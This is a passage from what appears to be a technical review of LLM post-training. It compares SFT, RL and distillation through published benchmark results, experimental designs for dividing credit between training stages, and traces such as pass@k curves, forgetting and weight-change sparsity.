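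The SFT results are harder to interpret, because SFT made the instruction-tuned model worse at the task it was being trained on. Alibaba had already trained this model to solve mathematics problems, and imitating a few thousand new solutions probably replaced a better way of solving them. The training settings may have made this worse, since the learning rate for full SFT was 40 times that for RL and the model went through the examples four times. Zhuang and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, but that didn't fix the problem for either SFT or distillation.

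The RL result for the base model, 34.2%, also looks weak, since Samineni and colleagues reached about 65% with GRPO on the same model and test. That gap is more than twice the gap between RL and SFT within this study. At this model size, the details of training and testing can matter more than the choice of method.

RL does less well when its reward is less reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning*, Han and Zhang (2025) trained the 0.5B base model to follow open-ended instructions, for which no automatic check exists. They used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. RL's win rate was 69.5% with the best of three reward models, and 53.0% and 53.5% with the other two. SFT's was 49.5% when it trained all the parameters and 57.5% with LoRA. The test had only 200 prompts, so differences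 of a few points mean little, but the best reward model led the others by about 16 points. A developer with either of the weaker reward models would have had no reason to prefer RL to SFT with LoRA.

### Distilling a stronger model or running RL directly

Zhuang and colleagues found distillation worse than RL, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have found the opposite. In 2025, DeepSeek reported trying both methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which is larger than the models discussed here. Direct RL brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while SFT on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model brought it to 72.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3 report compares RL and distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on the same test. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

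Differences between the teacher models probably explain much of the disagreement. R1 could solve problems that the 32B model would rarely have solved by sampling its own answers, and DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples. The 0.5B student was trained on solutions to school problems, nearly half of which it could already solve. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers matched RL in mathematics and did worse only on the general tests.

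The GPU-hours for distillation leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer who can download a suitable teacher doesn't need to train one, but a strong general model isn't always a good teacher for a particular task. In the experiment by Sang and colleagues, distillation beat direct GRPO only when the teacher had also been trained with RL on the task. It therefore makes sense to test the teacher on the task first. The delivery company could give a large model a few hundred customers' messages, and if it gets nearly all the function calls right, distillation will probably take less compute to produce a good small model. If the teacher makes the same mistakes as the student, the student will learn little from its answers.

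### Results on specialised tasks

On function calling, the results of Laskar and colleagues favoured SFT, while the earlier ToolRL study mostly favoured RL.

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on five tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. They were mainly interested in model merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained specialists into one model without further training. A company with one model for orders and another for complaints might merge them to avoid running both. The last two columns give each specialist's average score on its own task after it was merged with a specialist in another task using TIES, one of the study's four merging methods.

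| Task (scores in per cent) | SFT | RL | SFT, merged | RL, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 60.5 | 65.6 | 58.0 | 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 90.0 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 64.6 |
| Ranking documents | 52.8 | 55.7 | 51.3 | 53.1 |

Before merging, RL led by 3 to 5 points on three tasks and by 26 on following instructions, while SFT led by one point on logic puzzles. The data weren't matched, because SFT learned from fixed answers in public datasets while RL learned from answers the model sampled itself. RL's large lead on instructions may be because such tests mostly use programs to check whether a response obeys precise demands, such as a word limit, and RL lets a model practise against these checks directly. The puzzles came from templates, so the training and test puzzles were very similar,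 and imitating the training answers was enough to do well.

After merging, the SFT models lost more performance than the RL models on four of the five tasks, while the RL models lost slightly more on the fifth, ranking. Ren and colleagues tested whether the SFT models were more fragile in general by making random changes to the parameters, as large as those from merging. These did little harm to either kind of model. The damage came from the specific changes learned from the other task, which suggests that training on the two tasks pushed the same parameters in opposite directions.

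SFT had also changed the parameters much more than RL had. For mathematics, the overall size of the change was 6.50 after SFT, 2.36 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 0.78 after RL. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is SFT on the model's own answers, so its intermediate result suggests that much of the difference comes from who wrote the answers. Part of it may come from the learning rate, which developers usually set much lower for RL. Training on the model's wrong answers also helped RL. When the researchers left them out of the RL updates, the mathematics score fell from 64.6% to 58.5%, below SFT.

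*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) matched the data more closely, using the same 100,000 prompts and reference answers for both methods. SFT trained the model to imitate the reference answers. For RL, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward measured how similar each was in meaning to the reference. An embedding model, which turns texts with related meanings into similar lists of numbers, was used to measure this similarity. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after RL and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL.

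RL didn't do better on every task. With another set of 100,000 examples, SFT lowered the same model's score on competition mathematics from 25.0% to 20.0%, while RL left it almost unchanged. But SFT did better on programming problems, raising the score from 56.7% to 65.2%. RL raised it to 62.8% with one embedding model and not at all with another. Wang and colleagues work for Inflection AI and were testing their own method, which takes far more computation than SFT. They also adjusted RL's learning rate to the model family but used one rate for all the SFT runs. Their results still show that developers without a verifiable reward can use a set of example answers for RL.

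### When each method tends to win

SFT is the better choice when good examples exist and the model will face requests much like them. Both conditions held for the logic puzzles and for Laskar and colleagues' results on xLAM. SFT is also the better first step when the starting model can't yet produce answers that a program can read. An instruction-tuned model can usually do this already, so a further round of SFT on a few thousand mediocre examples can do more harm than good. Before trying RL, the developer should try fewer passes through the examples, a lower learning rate and several different correct answers per question. Each change costs little and addresses a weakness that has made SFT look worse in published comparisons.

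RL tends to do better than SFT when a program can check exactly what the developer wants and the model already succeeds some of the time. It is also safer when the model has to keep its other abilities or cope with changes in the rules. If the delivery company renamed its functions every few months and listed the current names in the prompt, a model that had memorised the old names would fail. The company could use RL to address this, or it could vary the names in its SFT examples so that the model had to read the prompt to find the right one. There is less published evidence on this kind of SFT, because experiments have mostly compared RL with SFT on examples that all follow one rule.

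If a much stronger model is available and does the task well, distillation, preferably on-policy, is often the best value. RL can then target the remaining errors.

An automatic check is sometimes better used to choose among a model's answers than to train the model with either method. Han and Zhang trained the 0.5B model with SFT on Countdown, the game of reaching a target number, and it solved 37% of the problems. When the model wrote several answers and a checker picked out a correct one, the score rose to 81% with no further training. This works because a checker can verify a Countdown solution without having it in advance. The delivery company can't do the same, because its software can't check whether the customer meant Friday.

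## How can an experiment divide the credit between the two methods?

A developer who trains a model with SFT and then with RL can't tell from the final score how much each method contributed. Testing the model between the stages shows how much the score rose during each one. It doesn't show what RL would have achieved without SFT, or whether more SFT would have added as much as RL did. To find out, the developer has to train several versions of the model from the same starting point.

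### Five arms

The smallest design that answers both questions has five arms. The scores in the table are invented, for use in a worked example.

| Arm | Invented score | Explanation that the arm can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | Training only repaired damage it had caused |
| SFT only | 62 | SFT produced the whole gain |
| RL only | 50 | RL would have done as well without SFT |
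| SFT, then RL | 68 | (the pipeline under test) |
| SFT, then more SFT with the data and compute that RL used | 66 | Any further training would have helped as much as RL |

A comparison that leaves out the starting model can make a loss look like a gain. *TUDUM* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Turkish. SFT changed the language of the reasoning but lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks to 75.8. RL then raised the average to 78.1, which recovered part of the loss but left the model no better than the original.

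Whether the SFT-only or RL-only arm scores higher can depend on the test. In *Salesforce Koa* (2026), Salesforce trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models with each method separately. On multi-turn function calling, RL raised the score from 54.1% to 59.5%, while SFT lowered it to 53.3%. On a mostly single-turn test of customer-management tasks, SFT raised the score from 0.84 to 0.88 and RL raised it to 0.86. The paper limits its conclusion to starting models that, like this one, have already had RL.

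Without the fifth arm, RL gets credit for extra examples and training steps as well as for its method. In the function-calling experiment by Laskar and colleagues, for example, using the second half of the examples for more SFT led to a higher score than using it for RL.

The developer also has to choose the answers for the extra SFT. If they are reference answers, the comparison measures the effect of RL as a whole, including the source of its answers. If they are correct rollouts saved from the RL run, both arms learn from the same correct answers, so the comparison measures what RL gains from sampling new answers during training and from penalising wrong ones.

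### A worked example

In the invented example, SFT and RL together raise the score by 28 points, from 40 to 68. SFT alone adds 22 points and RL alone adds 10, for a total of 32. The gains therefore overlap by 4 points, perhaps because either method can teach the model the output format. Because of this overlap, RL adds only 6 points to the SFT model, and SFT adds only 18 to a pipeline that already includes RL.

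The 28 points can be divided in two ways:

- counting SFT first: 22 for SFT and 6 for RL
- counting RL first: 10 for RL and 18 for SFT

Averaging the two gives 20 points for SFT and 8 for RL. These averages are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among partners. The method treats SFT and RL alike, and the shares always add up to the total, but dividing the credit this way is a convention rather than a measurement.

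The continued-SFT arm scores 66, so RL's advantage over a matched control is 2 points. More SFT would have produced 4 of the 6 points that RL added after SFT. The developer would need a large test and several training runs per arm to distinguish the remaining 2 points from chance.

A developer choosing between RL and stopping after SFT should use the 6-point figure, while one choosing between RL and more SFT should use the 2-point figure. The averaged share of 8 points is useful for summarising a finished project, but it doesn't correspond to either choice.

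### The same calculation with real scores

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran four of the five arms with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving out continued SFT. The paper gives two sets of averages for the same five mathematics tests, one in its analysis of SFT and RL and the other in its main results. The last two columns show the result of applying the averaging rule to each set.

| Scores in per cent | Start | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | SFT's share (points) | RL's share (points) |
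|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 34.0 | 47.3 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Main results | 23.5 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 54.5 | 18.0 | 13.0 |

RL gets more of the credit in the first set, where it adds 5.2 points after SFT, and SFT gets more in the second, where RL adds only 0.2. The RL-only score is almost identical in both, so the reversal comes mainly from the scores of the starting model and the SFT model. One badly measured or badly trained arm can therefore change which method gets more of the credit.

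Fu and colleagues also ran the stages in reverse, and SFT after RL lowered the score from 49.4% to 37.4%. The 3.1 points that SFT adds to RL in the first set therefore apply only when SFT comes first.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two reasons why SFT arms score too low, one of which was poor tuning. They repeated SFT with the settings from *SRFT*, which proposes a method that applies SFT and RL together in one stage, and scored 48.3% on a set of six tests. Raising the learning rate tenfold, halving the batch size and changing the learning-rate schedule brought the score to 53.8%. This reduced the lead of the *SRFT* method over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

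The other reason was faulty software. To save memory, training programs often split a batch into parts and add up the parts' gradients before updating the model. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the first part's gradient when some of the work ran on the computer's main processor, so most of each batch had no effect. A second bug, in the program OpenRLHF, gave the tokens in some parts too much weight. Fixing both raised the SFT score from 48.3% to 54.0%. The methods that mixed SFT and RL ran on other software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the lead that several papers reported for them came from comparing them with faulty SFT runs.

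After the corrections, SFT averaged 52.2% on six mathematics tests and SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0%, over three complete repetitions of the pipeline. The best published score for a mixed method was 53.2%.

### What the arms can have in common

A developer can give the arms of the experiment the same prompts, the same number of correct answers, the same total number of answers, the same computation or the same tuning effort. The first three are among the criteria that Hou and colleagues compared. Matching the arms on one criterion usually makes them differ on another.

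Suppose the delivery company has 2,000 messages and runs RL with eight rollouts per message, and 6,000 of the 16,000 rollouts are correct. SFT with one reference call per message uses the same prompts but a third as many correct answers. Matching the 6,000 correct rollouts would take three reference calls per message, but many messages have only one right call, so most of the added calls would be copies. Matching all 16,000 rollouts would mean imitating 10,000 wrong calls or finding 10,000 more right ones.

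For computation, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, use this approximation:

T = 5/3 × N × r × L

N is the number of prompts, r the number of rollouts for each, L the length of a rollout in tokens, and T the number of SFT tokens that need the same computation. The factor 5/3 fits a common estimate that training on a token takes three times as much computation as a single pass through the model. Each RL token then needs one pass to generate it, one to compare it with the starting model and the equivalent of three for training, for a total of five, while each SFT token needs only the three for training.

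With eight rollouts per message, the company's RL run uses as much computation as 8 × 5/3 ≈ 13 passes through an SFT set with one answer of the same length per message. Matching that by repeating the 2,000 SFT examples 13 times would probably make the model overfit, and adding new examples would give SFT data that RL never had. The formula also counts operations rather than hours. Generating text one token at a time tends to use a GPU less efficiently than training does, so arms with equal computation may still need different numbers of GPU hours.

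Even when budgets are well matched, the better method can depend on how hard the problems are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested five ways of dividing a fixed budget between supervised training and RL, using models of only 100 million parameters and synthetic arithmetic problems. Giving RL 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while giving it 80% worked better on much harder problems.

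Budget often limits how closely an experiment can match its SFT and RL arms. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), which trained a model to correct or retract its own errors, SFT improved on the starting model by 8 points in one setting but trailed RL by more than 15. The researchers had tried several SFT configurations with little success and judged it too expensive to build an SFT dataset comparable to RL's. The gap therefore reflects both the difference in method and RL's larger amount of data. The researchers also scored the SFT model with only one seed.

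Matching two RL runs with different rewards is much easier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes four such runs on a model that SFT had already taught to reason in the user's language. All four used the same 2,000 prompts, seed, data order and hardware. In Greek, RL with the full reward reduced answer-format failures from 24.1% to 2.5%, while a control run with a random reward reduced them only to 22.1%. SFT therefore gets the credit for the model reasoning in the user's language, and RL gets the credit for the improvement in answer format.

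### DeepScaleR's gain, stage by stage

Most published models come without these arms, but sometimes the model from each stage of training is available for testing, as with DeepScaleR. Alibaba made the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into it through SFT, and another team then trained the result with RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the models from all three stages. Scores are in per cent, and the last two columns show how many points each stage added and its share of the total gain.

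| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL | Added by SFT | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 37.0 | 17.4 (68%) | 8.3 (32%) |
| AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 16.6 (67%) | 8.0 (33%) |
| AMC 2023 | 44.0 | 71.5 | 76.2 | 27.5 (85%) | 4.7 (15%) |
| OlympiadBench | 26.0 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 26.4 (89%) | 3.1 (11%) |
| MATH-500 | 51.7 | 84.9 | 87.8 | 33.2 (92%) | 2.9 (8%) |
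| Minerva | 11.3 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 19.2 (97%) | 0.5 (3%) |

SFT added more than RL on every test. RL's share of the improvement was largest on the two AIME tests, where the distilled model still failed more than 70% of the problems. On MATH-500 it failed only 15%, which left little for RL to improve.

This split always counts SFT first, so SFT gets the credit for any gain that either method could have produced alone. The re-evaluation also includes Oat-Zero, which a different team trained from the same base model with RL alone. It scored 73.5% on MATH-500, 21.8 points above the base model. If we use Oat-Zero as the missing RL-only arm, the averaging rule raises RL's share on MATH-500 from 8% to about 34%. On AIME 2024, where Oat-Zero reached only 16.0%, RL's share falls from 32% to about 25%. These figures are rough, because Oat-Zero and DeepScaleR differ in their training data and recipes.

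The split is only indicative for other reasons too. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed the Qwen2.5-Math models 4,096 tokens per answer and the distilled models 32,768. The distilled model often writes more than 16,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so part of what SFT added may come from having room for a long solution. The stages in the chain also come from separate projects, and nobody tried to match their data or computation. No arm continued SFT, so the comparison can't show what more distillation would have achieved.

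The SFT stage also passed on the results of RL, because its teacher, R1, was a much larger model that DeepSeek had trained with RL. The table supports the claim that distillation from R1 contributed most of the gain, but not that SFT on ordinary worked solutions would have done so.

### How SFT changes what RL can do

Dividing the credit is difficult because the effect of RL depends heavily on the SFT that came before it. RL needs some correct, readable answers to reinforce, and SFT can train the model to produce them. In *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents on several tasks in turn, RL without prior SFT reduced the share of validly formatted responses on search tasks, and more responses reached the length limit. Limozin and colleagues saw a similar dependence with Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with little mathematical training. After SFT, the model began RL with an average reward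 of about 60%, and RL raised its test score from 33.9% to 43.7%. Methods that mixed SFT and RL from the start began with almost no reward, and the best of them reached a test score of 21.5%.

SFT can also produce gains that RL would have made without it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT followed by RL. Models that went through the same examples eight times scored higher after SFT than models that went through them twice, but lower after RL. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score well above the base model's, but the score after RL was no higher than with RL alone, and in some runs it was lower. A developer who tested such a model between the two stages would credit SFT with most of the gain, although RL alone would have reached the same score.

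In one group of Llama3-8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. It still predicted the models' final order fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means identical order. Pass@64 had a higher rank correlation, 0.95, probably because it measures how often the model can produce a right answer for RL to find. The rank correlation for loss on held-out SFT examples was 0.94. Kang and colleagues reported the best result from at least four RL runs for each recipe, so every final score partly reflects luck.

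Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show in *Select and Improve* why models with equal SFT scores can respond so differently to RL. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10 and each number has a random new name. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model can solve either kind by working forwards or backwards through the steps, but working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards the second.

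The SFT examples showed forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, depending on the model. After SFT, all three models solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. The researchers then ran the same RL on all three, using problems with six to nine steps. The table gives the percentage scores on problems of that length.

| Solutions in the SFT examples | Before RL | After RL | Added by RL |
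|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 1.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 26.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 48.7 |

The model that had seen both strategies learned to match the strategy to the problem within about 40 RL steps. The other two models had each seen only one strategy, and RL did not produce the missing one in either.

When the SFT examples included chains of at least two problems, RL extended the models' skill to chains of three to five. RL had no effect without such examples, even though the models could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that another group found RL did teach this kind of composition, so the result may depend on the task.

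### When the methods interact

Given such results, one could object that the improvement can't be credited to either method alone. In the arithmetic experiment, adding backward solutions to the forward ones lowered the score by 10 points before RL but raised it by 37 points after RL, so neither the added examples nor RL was useful without the other.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of SFT that gives less weight to a token if the rest of the example is something the model itself would be unlikely to write. After identical RL, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3% of a set of logic puzzles if it had first been trained with this version, and 13.1% if it had been trained with ordinary SFT. The researchers changed only the SFT stage, but they did so to make RL more effective, so it would be arbitrary to assign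 the 25-point difference to either method. In the same study, the SFT variant that gave this model its best score before RL gave it its worst score afterwards.

The objection is right that such a gain can't be divided into a share for each method, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its height. The averaging rule produces a number only by splitting the joint effect equally.

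But an experiment can still show definitively which of two complete training plans is better. In the invented example, dropping RL lowers the score by 6 points, dropping SFT lowers it by 18, and replacing RL with more SFT lowers it by 2. In the arithmetic experiment, the best pipeline loses 49 points without RL and 37 without the backward solutions. These losses don't add up to the total gain, and they don't have to, because each one measures the effect of a different practical choice.

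This kind of comparison also works when training has no separate stages. Jiang and colleagues describe a growing number of methods that combine imitation and reward in a single update. A developer can retrain a model trained this way once without the imitation part and once without the reward part, and see how much the score falls each time.

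## Can one tell from the finished model which method was used?

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually gets its weights and a short description, but no training records. RL-trained models often give less varied answers than SFT-trained ones, lose less of their earlier ability, and differ from their starting model in fewer weights. But other factors, such as the learning rate or the source of the training answers, can also produce each of these differences. Most tests for them also require the exact starting model, which may carry traces of earlier training, such as the distillation from larger models that produced Qwen3-0.6B.

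### Success over many attempts

The best-known trace appears in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. But a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stayed above its base model throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, while distillation can add new ones. If that always held, a reader could plot pass@k for a model and its starting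 model, and take a crossing of the two curves as a sign of RL.

Pass@k at large k depends on rare successes. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers that rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%, while pass@1 hardly changes.

Other researchers disputed how general the pattern is. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity after RL in their re-evaluation, but ten runs per problem can't show what happens over a hundred. Nvidia's ProRL team argued that RL extends the range of problems a model can solve if training runs for long enough on varied tasks.

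Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, checked whether the published crossings were larger than chance would produce. Scores at neighbouring values of k are computed from the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang required the RL-trained model to be significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, using a single confidence band for the whole curve. Of nine public RL-trained models, six had curves that visibly crossed those of their starting models, but only one passed this test, and narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing several models.

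The token limit also affected whether the curves crossed. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR's curve didn't cross its starting model's with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The curves did cross at 16,000, but chance could explain the crossing. At 32,000, the crossing was statistically significant. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of DeepScaleR's.

Yang then tested models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with the 32,000-token limit. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead of its starting model with one attempt and 2.0 points behind with 128. ProRL's 1.5B model went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Both reversals were significant, so prolonged RL did not prevent the loss. But two RL-trained 7B models showed no significant loss at any number of attempts, and one stayed ahead throughout.

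The losses came from a small group of problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, ProRL's starting model solved 33 that ProRL never solved, while ProRL solved about 11 that its starting model had not. On most of the lost problems, ProRL kept giving the same wrong answer. The roughly 11 gains don't prove that RL taught something new, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has about an even chance of missing it 128 times in a row. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found gains hidden by larger losses. When the researchers applied RL only to problems that the model had failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

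The most direct comparison of the two methods is Yang's own training experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four GRPO runs used 8,000 problems, and one SFT run used the 1,405 of those problems that had reference solutions.

| | Starting model | GRPO (four runs) | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different final answers per problem, in 256 attempts | 18.2 | 4.0–4.4 | 8.6 |
| Share of attempts giving the most common answer | 51% | 83–85% | 69% |
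| Problems solved in 4,096 attempts, out of 3,000, compared with the starting model | – | 10 to 17 fewer | 24 more |

All four GRPO runs fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts, but the crossing was significant in only one of them. SFT stayed significantly ahead throughout. These results fit the original claim, although the differences at 4,096 attempts are less than 1% of the problems.

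Such small differences require many samples to detect. Yang estimates that it takes about 270,000 sampled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss, and more than 16 million for one of the GRPO runs. Even a well-measured curve can suggest the wrong method. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), RL with a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems raised both pass@1 and pass@256, so its curves would not look like those of ordinary RL.

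Distillation can also produce the narrower range of answers usually associated with RL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained students of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to match a teacher's token probabilities, using either forward or reverse KL divergence. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability, and reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. Among students trained on their own answers, pass@1 was similar under both, but pass@10 was lower with reverse KL. A model that gains little from extra attempts may therefore have been trained without RL.

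### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this damage in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training it on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. At the same score on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more.

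The researchers found that the best predictor of forgetting was the distance between the trained model and its starting model on prompts from the new task:

distance = average of [log p(y | x, starting model) − log p(y | x, trained model)]

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer sampled from the starting model. Anyone with the weights of both the starting and finished models can calculate this distance without knowing how the model was trained. The distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models. The 96% figure that Lambert quotes in his textbook comes from a toy experiment with a small image classifier.

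The distance between the finished model and its starting point doesn't identify the method, because SFT can also keep that distance small. When the researchers repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, the trade-off between learning and forgetting looked like GRPO's. SFT on an RL-trained model's answers also matched RL. In the toy experiment, SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour caused even less forgetting than RL. An offline method that penalised wrong answers behaved like ordinary SFT, so the penalty made little difference.

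Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Piskorz and colleagues tested that explanation in distillation by changing which model generated the answers and keeping the rest of the training the same. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student or the teacher generated the answers. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11 to 14 points in both cases. With forward KL, the model did almost as well on the new task at the lower rate as at the higher one.

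The two studies' findings on distance don't necessarily conflict, since a lower learning rate also tends to keep a model closer to its starting point. Their findings on how much on-policy data matters do conflict. The distillation experiment used a teacher from the same model family and no reward, so it can't establish how much on-policy data matters in RL. It shows that a cautious SFT run can cause very little forgetting, so little forgetting is weak evidence of RL. Heavy forgetting is somewhat better evidence of SFT, though an aggressive RL run might cause it too.

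### Changed weights

A reader with the weights from before and after training can also count how many differ. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues did this for published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), treating differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across nearly all parts of the network. They define RL broadly, including methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

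The same study contains exceptions that make this gap an unreliable test, even though it looks large. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a form of SFT, left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which uses fixed pairs, left only about 7% unchanged when the model had not first had SFT on similar data. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the share of weights changed depended mainly on how close the training answers were to what the model would have written.

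Later work showed that much of the effect comes from rounding. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that this format loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 must therefore move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is typical for RL, the usual optimiser moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so changing the stored value takes about 26 steps in the same direction. During GRPO runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights received a training signal at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

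When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a higher-precision 32-bit format, the models were equally good but the weight changes were no longer sparse. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which only 0.54% of a 30-billion-parameter model's float32 weights stayed the same after an update. A reader who downloads a bfloat16 file can't recover the changes that rounding removed.

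*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms that rounding affects SFT too. Rounding hides more of RL's changes mainly because developers usually train with RL at lower learning rates. For the models in the 2025 comparison, Piskorz and colleagues found a median learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the RL and preference methods. In their own distillation runs, 85% to 90% of the weights barely changed at the lower learning rate, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher one. Training on the student's own answers never made the changes sparser.

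But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. One of the preference-trained models in the 2025 comparison was trained at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, higher than the rates used for two of the three SFT models, and 77% of its weights were still unchanged. The number of training steps probably also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights fell during an RL run before levelling off at around 80%.

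*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing difference more visible. It claims that RL avoids the weights that matter most to a matrix's main directions, and so preserves the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies different input patterns. It claims that SFT distorts these values. Checking them would then be a test that depends less on rounding, but two other studies contradict the claim. *GRRR* (2026) examined 29 training stages and found that SFT and RL both left the singular values almost unchanged. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports the same for the matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another.

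If a developer applied SFT and then RL, comparing the final model with the base model would mostly show the changes from SFT. In the model-merging experiment by Ren and colleagues, the total change in the weights was about eight times as large after SFT as after RL. The reader would need the checkpoint from between the two stages to see what RL changed.

### Length, variety and style

Someone who can only send prompts to the model has less evidence. Answer length is easy to measure, but RL can change it in either direction. DeepScaleR writes much shorter answers than its starting model, but when Samineni and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with GRPO, its wrong answers grew longer. In Yang's tests with the 32,000-token limit, DeepScaleR reached the limit in 0.7% of its answers and its starting model in 7.8%. Skywork-OR1-7B, another RL-trained model, reached it in 7.6% and its starting model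 in 2.8%. Supervised fine-tuning may also produce long answers if the teacher model reasons at length.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is more informative. It usually falls during RL. In Yang's experiments, the number of different answers per problem fell from 18 to about 4 after GRPO, but only to 9 after SFT. This comparison involved one starting model, and the reader needs the starting model's figure, measured at the same temperature, to interpret the finished model's. Low entropy doesn't fully explain the pass@k losses. When Yue and colleagues raised an RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

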